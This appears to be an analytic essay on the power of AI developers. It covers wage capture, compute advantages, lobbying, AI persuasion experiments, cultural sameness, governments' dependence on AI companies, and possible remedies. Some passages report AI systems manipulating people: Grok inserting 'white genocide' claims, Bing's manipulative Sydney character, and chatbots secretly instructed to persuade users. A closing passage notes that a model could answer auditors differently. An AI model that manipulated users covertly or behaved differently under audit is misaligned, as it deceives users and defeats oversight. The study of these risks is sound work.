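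The larger question is whether AI companies will capture the wages now paid for other kinds of work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $18 trillion a year. If employers moved 1% of it from wages to AI models, developers would take in $180 billion a year, nearly six times the revenue of the recording industry.

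Korinek and Vipra write that if a model could do every cognitive task, the market for such models would be the entire economy. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth, in which case the concentration of AI companies would hardly matter. Generative AI revenue has grown much faster than a pessimist would have expected. The whole market was worth about $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic now takes in that much in 16 days. But revenue does not measure how much AI adds to the economy, so Acemoglu's estimate could still be roughly right.

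### Computing and staff

A developer that earns more can buy more computing power and hire better researchers, which helps it build a better model and earn still more. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that this makes concentration a built-in feature of the industry rather than a temporary stage. Developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power and data, and each round of investment builds on the data, software and skills of the last.

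Anthropic's computing costs are an example of one advantage of size. The company says computing it rents at short notice costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and is signing longer contracts to replace it. A start-up that can't promise to spend billions of dollars for years has to pay the higher price for all its computing.

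So far, however, most of the money comes from investors, not profits. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. At that rate it would need more than 14 years to earn the $146.6 billion it already has in cash, short-term investments and available credit. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), yet it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who hope for future rent can therefore fund a developer's lead even if the rent never arrives.

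Garicano and Saa-Requejo think frontier developers may not keep large profits. In their view, a developer has to put every dollar it earns into the next model, or its rivals will catch up. They compare this to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI that, since 2016, each year's frontier models have cost about 2.4 times as much to train as the previous year's. At that rate, if a model costs $1 billion today, its successor four years later would cost $33 billion. Few companies could pay that, and those that could might still earn little.

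The two leaders' results look more like competition than a runaway lead by either one. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter after it released new models and cut prices. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% from 144% in the previous quarter, and it gave up about $600 million of revenue through lower prices and discounts. OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its sales pace was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

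A developer's lead would be worth more if models did much of the research on their successors. If one developer is three months ahead and AI makes research three times as fast for everyone, its lead equals nine months of progress at the old speed, a difference customers would notice. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Its rivals are automating their research too, so automation could widen the gap between the few leaders and everyone else without making any one leader dominant.

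### Lobbying and campaigns

Companies can also spend money on changing the rules. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. They argue that AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation to protect their future profits.

AI money went to both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 US elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that favours light regulation, with commitments of more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Although these sums are large in politics, they are small for the companies. Anthropic, for example, takes in $20 million in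 less than three hours at its third-quarter rate.

After the November midterms, the newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups in favour of safety rules had done well. Most of the industry's donors evidently did not get the result they wanted, though Anthropic had helped fund the side that did well. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins for many reasons, so the election is a poor test of what the money achieved.

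Elections may be the least promising use of a developer's money, because political advertising usually has small effects. A company can gain more by influencing the wording of a bill, which few voters follow. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $100 million a year. That is about half a day's revenue for Anthropic, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. A large developer can therefore profit from a strict rule as well as from a lax one, so its support for regulation doesn't reveal its motive.

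### What people read and hear

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence people would try to be subtler, and two experiments from 2026 help estimate how much influence it could have.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people in Britain to discuss a political issue by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and asked how far they agreed with a policy before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for an average of eight hours. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people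 could give up to £1 of real money to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

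Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the model's supplier could gain power even if everyone had equal access. Suppose both sides in a referendum want to use the most persuasive model, but its developer lets it argue for only one of them, so the other has to rely on people. On the figures above, the favoured side would have an advantage of 5.6 points per conversation at first and 1.5 points months later. The developer could give one side this advantage without charging a high price.

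But people have to take part in such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could secretly persuade people during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, gave voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version was instructed to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

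| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The hidden version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely. Users who did come across it changed their minds only a little, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a full argument. Users of the hidden version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

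A shift of one point among 50 million voters would be 500,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, but the margin of error on that estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A determined company might achieve a larger shift, because Velez and colleagues kept their instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade. But the result may also overstate a company's influence, because they chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions and paid participants to use the chatbot. Together, the two experiments suggest that a developer's power over opinion depends less on how persuasive its model is than on how often people ask it about politics.

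Neither experiment covers stories or songs. Someone who asks for a bedtime story has no reason to look for an opinion in it, but the model still determines which characters are brave, which jobs they have and how the conflict ends. If the same few models make similar choices for everybody, this influence arises without anyone planning it.

There is evidence that generative AI makes writing more alike, even across different models. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more alike. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions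 of two ideas, that time is a river or that time is a weaver, so switching to a rival's model would not have added much variety.

Human requests can increase variety. On the stock-image site, the variety of new images rose by about 6% after AI images arrived, because customers and sellers wanted many different things. Models may add variety in subject matter while narrowing style and phrasing. For example, a story that someone requests about her own dog has a unique subject, but its plot may resemble many others.

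Habits can also spread between models without anyone choosing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in the past, ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear with them. That limit becomes weaker if AI systems can also create and spread ideas.

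A developer can have this kind of influence without making a profit. Suppose 20 companies offer bedtime stories, all using the same open-weight model, and competition holds their prices at cost. Each has 5% of the market, so the usual concentration score is 500. If market share is instead counted by the model that writes the stories, the score is 10,000, the highest possible. The companies earn no rent and the developer may earn nothing, but the developer's choices during training affect every story. Low prices could increase its influence, because more families would use these services.

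### Governments that depend on AI companies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Citizens can vote and choose what to buy, but the need for their labour also protects them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its population, and one that needs soldiers and officials has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. If AI does this work, people may still vote, but the government would no longer need them in the way that gave their votes force. AI companies may not be in control either, since a firm that insists on human decisions could lose to one that delegates them to software.

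*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens, and economists have found that many resource-rich countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become the new collectors of rent and governments to depend increasingly on taxes from them. They suggest watching tax revenue for signs of this. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

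Oil does not always have this effect. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway did best, and it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can break the resource curse, but that few countries have them. They also think AI would strain institutions more than oil does, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run it.

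No government depends on taxes from frontier developers yet. A company with an operating loss, such as Anthropic in the third quarter, owes little corporate income tax. Governments could come to depend on the developers' services before they depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to push governments to use AI in defence and administration. Garicano and Saa-Requejo warn that countries without their own models could find that others ration their access or use it as a weapon.

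Competition is one answer to these arguments, because a developer that sells at cost earns no rent. But it protects customers more than workers. Suppose AI replaces $10 million of a company's wages. If one developer can charge $8 million for the software, it gets most of the gain. If rivals and open-weight models cut the price to $1 million, the company or its customers get most of it. In both cases the workers lose $10 million, and the government loses the taxes on those wages. Cheap models would remove the developer's power, but they would not restore the bargaining power that workers lost.

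Governments also have authority that no company can match. They control courts, police, building permits and electricity grids, and a lawsuit made Anthropic pay authors $1.5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but worry that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work will have less reason to use its authority on their behalf. That worry is harder to test, because every government so far has needed its citizens' work.

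Another objection is that gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). People losing their income can still vote for a while, and can use their votes to slow the change or share its gains. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies that gain from AI can spend the gains on politics and public opinion. The midterm results are mild evidence against that argument, at least at the current level of spending.

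### Remedies

A remedy that removes a developer's profits may not reduce its influence on culture, and one that raises public money may make a government more dependent on the developer.

| Remedy | Power it could limit | Problem it could leave or worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | A lasting lead and prices far above cost | Many cheap services with the same habits |
| Windfall tax | Spending on politics and computing | Public budgets that rely on AI companies |
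| Public or open-weight models | Dependence on a few suppliers | Slant in a model that everyone shares |
| Rules on recommendation and disclosure | Hidden persuasion and self-promotion | Profits and a lead in computing |

Korinek and Vipra see competition policy as a check on political power as well as on prices. Regulators could, for example, stop a company that controls data centres from shutting out rival developers. Regulators should be cautious about breaking up developers, because each part would have to repeat the same expensive research. Competition also speeds up the race for computing power, and it gives developers a reason to make their models' stories less alike only if customers notice the similarity.

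A windfall tax has to fall on rent but not on quasi-rent, the earnings that recover development costs. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion on a model and earns $60 billion from it after running costs. A 50% tax on the $20 billion of rent takes $10 billion and leaves the company a reason to build the next model. A 50% tax on all $60 billion leaves $30 billion, which doesn't cover the development cost. Even a well-designed tax on profits would collect nothing from a company that spends everything it earns on competing with other developers, however powerful it had become.

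If the tax did raise a great deal, the government would become dependent in the way Drago and Laine describe. Norway makes its budget less sensitive to any one year's revenue by putting its oil money into a fund, now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A fund that gave every American the same stake would need about $100 trillion, nearly 40 times the combined valuation of $2.65 trillion at which OpenAI is raising money and Anthropic hopes to sell its shares. Taxes on frontier developers alone could not raise nearly that much, so such a fund would need to own shares across the economy.

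Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers pay for a shared open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. It would cap what the leaders could charge and give governments something to use if a supplier cut them off. One reader replied that if models are becoming cheap, Europe should support companies that use them instead of spending public money on another one. The proposal makes more sense as insurance than as an investment, because its value is greatest if competition fails. It would not help with sameness, and a model that governments control could give them influence over what citizens read. Kulveit and colleagues warn that giving the state power over culture weakens one of the checks on the state. Several public models from different countries would therefore be safer than one.

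Rules on recommendation would apply to platforms more than to model owners, but a company such as Google is both. Listeners can't see when a streaming service recommends generated songs because it earns more from them. A regulator could make the service disclose when it promotes works that it owns or pays less for. A label that says "made by AI" would be less useful against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Publishing the instructions that a company gives its chatbot would help more, because people could then see an order to argue for a policy.

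Audits can check whether the published instructions are complete. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. If a chatbot normally mentions basic income in five of its answers to 1,000 ordinary questions, and one month it does so in 34, auditors would be right to ask why. A company could try to recognise the auditors' questions and answer them differently, so auditors would need to use real users' conversations, with permission. A slant that a model has had since its first release would be harder to find, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Auditors could compare it with other companies' models, but that would not reveal a slant that all the models had learned.
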